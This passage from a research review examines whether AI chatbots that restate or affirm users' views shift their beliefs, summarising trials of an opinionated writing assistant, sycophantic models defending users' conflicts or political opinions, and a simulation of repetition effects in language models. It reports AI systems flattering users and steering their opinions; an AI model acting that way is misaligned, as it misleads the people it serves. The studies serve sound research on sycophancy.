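Writing with a model is more like the curated loop than debating with one is, because the writer reads suggested text and decides whether to use it. In an early experiment of this kind, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that favoured one side. Both their posts and their answers to a later survey moved towards the assistant's view.

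The experiment is evidence that suggestions made during writing can influence what the writer thinks, even when the writer can reject them. But the opinion came from the assistant, while in a curated loop it comes from the user. The suggestions could also give people arguments they had not considered. The result is therefore closer to persuasion than to restatement, and it doesn't show what would happen if the assistant only restated the writer's own points.

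### Why repetition can't take the credit

The table gives the answers to the four questions for the main trials. The number of restatements is unknown for all of them.

| Trial | Was the claim the participant's own? | What the model did with it | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat (800 people) | Yes, a view of their own past conflict | Defended the person's actions over eight rounds | A model that condemned them | 1.03 points higher on a seven-point scale |
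| Rathje and colleagues, first experiment (1,083 people) | Yes, a political opinion | Affirmed it in a short chat | A chat about pets | Extremity up 2.68 percentage points, certainty up 4.04 |
| Rathje and colleagues, third experiment (1,183 people) | Yes, a political opinion | Affirmed it without giving facts | A model that disagreed without giving facts | No difference in extremity |
| Batista and Griffiths (557 people) | Yes, a guess made in the study | Gave two new examples that fitted it | Two examples that contradicted it | Confidence up 9.5 points, compared with a fall of 20.6 |
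| Costello and colleagues, second experiment (814 people) | Partly, a theory they named but were unsure about | Argued for it in up to ten exchanges | A model that argued against it | Belief up 11.9 points, compared with a fall of 12.9 |

The live chat about personal conflicts shows how hard it is to credit any of these results to repetition. The agreeing model probably restated many participants' views, and they ended up 1.03 points surer that they were right. But several other things differed between the two groups:

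1. The models took opposite sides, so some of the gap may come from people who lost confidence after criticism.
2. The models raised different points. Cheng and colleagues found that agreeing replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective.
3. The agreeing model approved of what people had done, which they could take as a sign that an informed judge was on their side. They may also have enjoyed the praise and gone easier on themselves.
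4. Eight rounds gave both groups time to think, but probably about different things. One group may have spent the time on excuses and the other on objections.

The amount of repetition, however, may have differed very little between the groups. A model has to describe someone's behaviour to condemn it, and may repeat their justification before rejecting it. If both groups read their own account equally often, repetition did not contribute to the gap between them, even if it affected both strongly.

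Other comparison groups only partly isolate the effect of restatement. People who chat about pets don't reread their opinion on gun control, but they also don't spend that time thinking about gun control. A chatbot without special instructions keeps them on the subject, but it may also restate their opinion. Removing facts from the agreeing chatbot's replies still leaves both praise and restatement. None of these trials compares a model that only restates a claim with one that discusses the same subject without restating it.

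Repetition could still have contributed. In the headline experiments, its effect was about 3% to 4% of the length of the rating scale, roughly the same size as the agreeing chatbot's effects on political attitudes. Because the measures are different, this doesn't show that repetition caused those effects, but it isn't obviously too weak to have played a part.

The trials also measured belief soon after a single conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report an effect that develops over time, but on how people experience contact with other people, not on whether they believe a claim.

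### Simulated participants

Researchers could vary repetition much more easily if language models could stand in for human participants. Bouleimen and colleagues tested this idea by having four models play social media users. Each model read five feeds of four posts each, with one post appearing in every feed. The model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The researchers did this with 100 statements and collected separate ratings of truth, importance, interest and sentiment, about 336,000 in all. The table shows how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones.

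| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | -0.15 | -0.11 | -0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | -0.04 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | -0.26 | -0.08 |

Qwen's truth ratings rose slightly more than Gemma's, but its importance ratings rose even more. Bouleimen and colleagues therefore interpret Qwen's result as mere exposure and Gemma's as an illusory truth effect. The difference is one of degree, because Gemma's other ratings also rose. The two models would have seemed almost identical on truth ratings alone.

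Trials with people need the same check, because Rathje and colleagues found that validation affected how much people enjoyed a chat, while facts affected their attitudes.

Simulations like this can't replace experiments with people, because the result depends on the model. Repetition raised truth ratings by a full point in two models and not at all in GPT-5-nano. In an earlier study that Bouleimen and colleagues cite, Griffin and colleagues (2023) found an effect specific to truth in an older OpenAI model. The simulation doesn't show which of these models a human reader would resemble.

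The number of ratings also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. When the researchers ran the same feed three times, the models gave almost identical ratings, so the repeat runs can't be counted as extra participants. The surrounding posts accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, about as much as the statements themselves (24%).

The models also still had the earlier feeds in their input when they rated the statements, whereas a person would have had to remember them. A week's delay weakens the effect in people, but it has no obvious equivalent for a model that still has the whole text available. The researchers also supplied the statements in the repeated posts, so the simulated users had no ideas of their own to recognise, forget or mistake for somebody else's.
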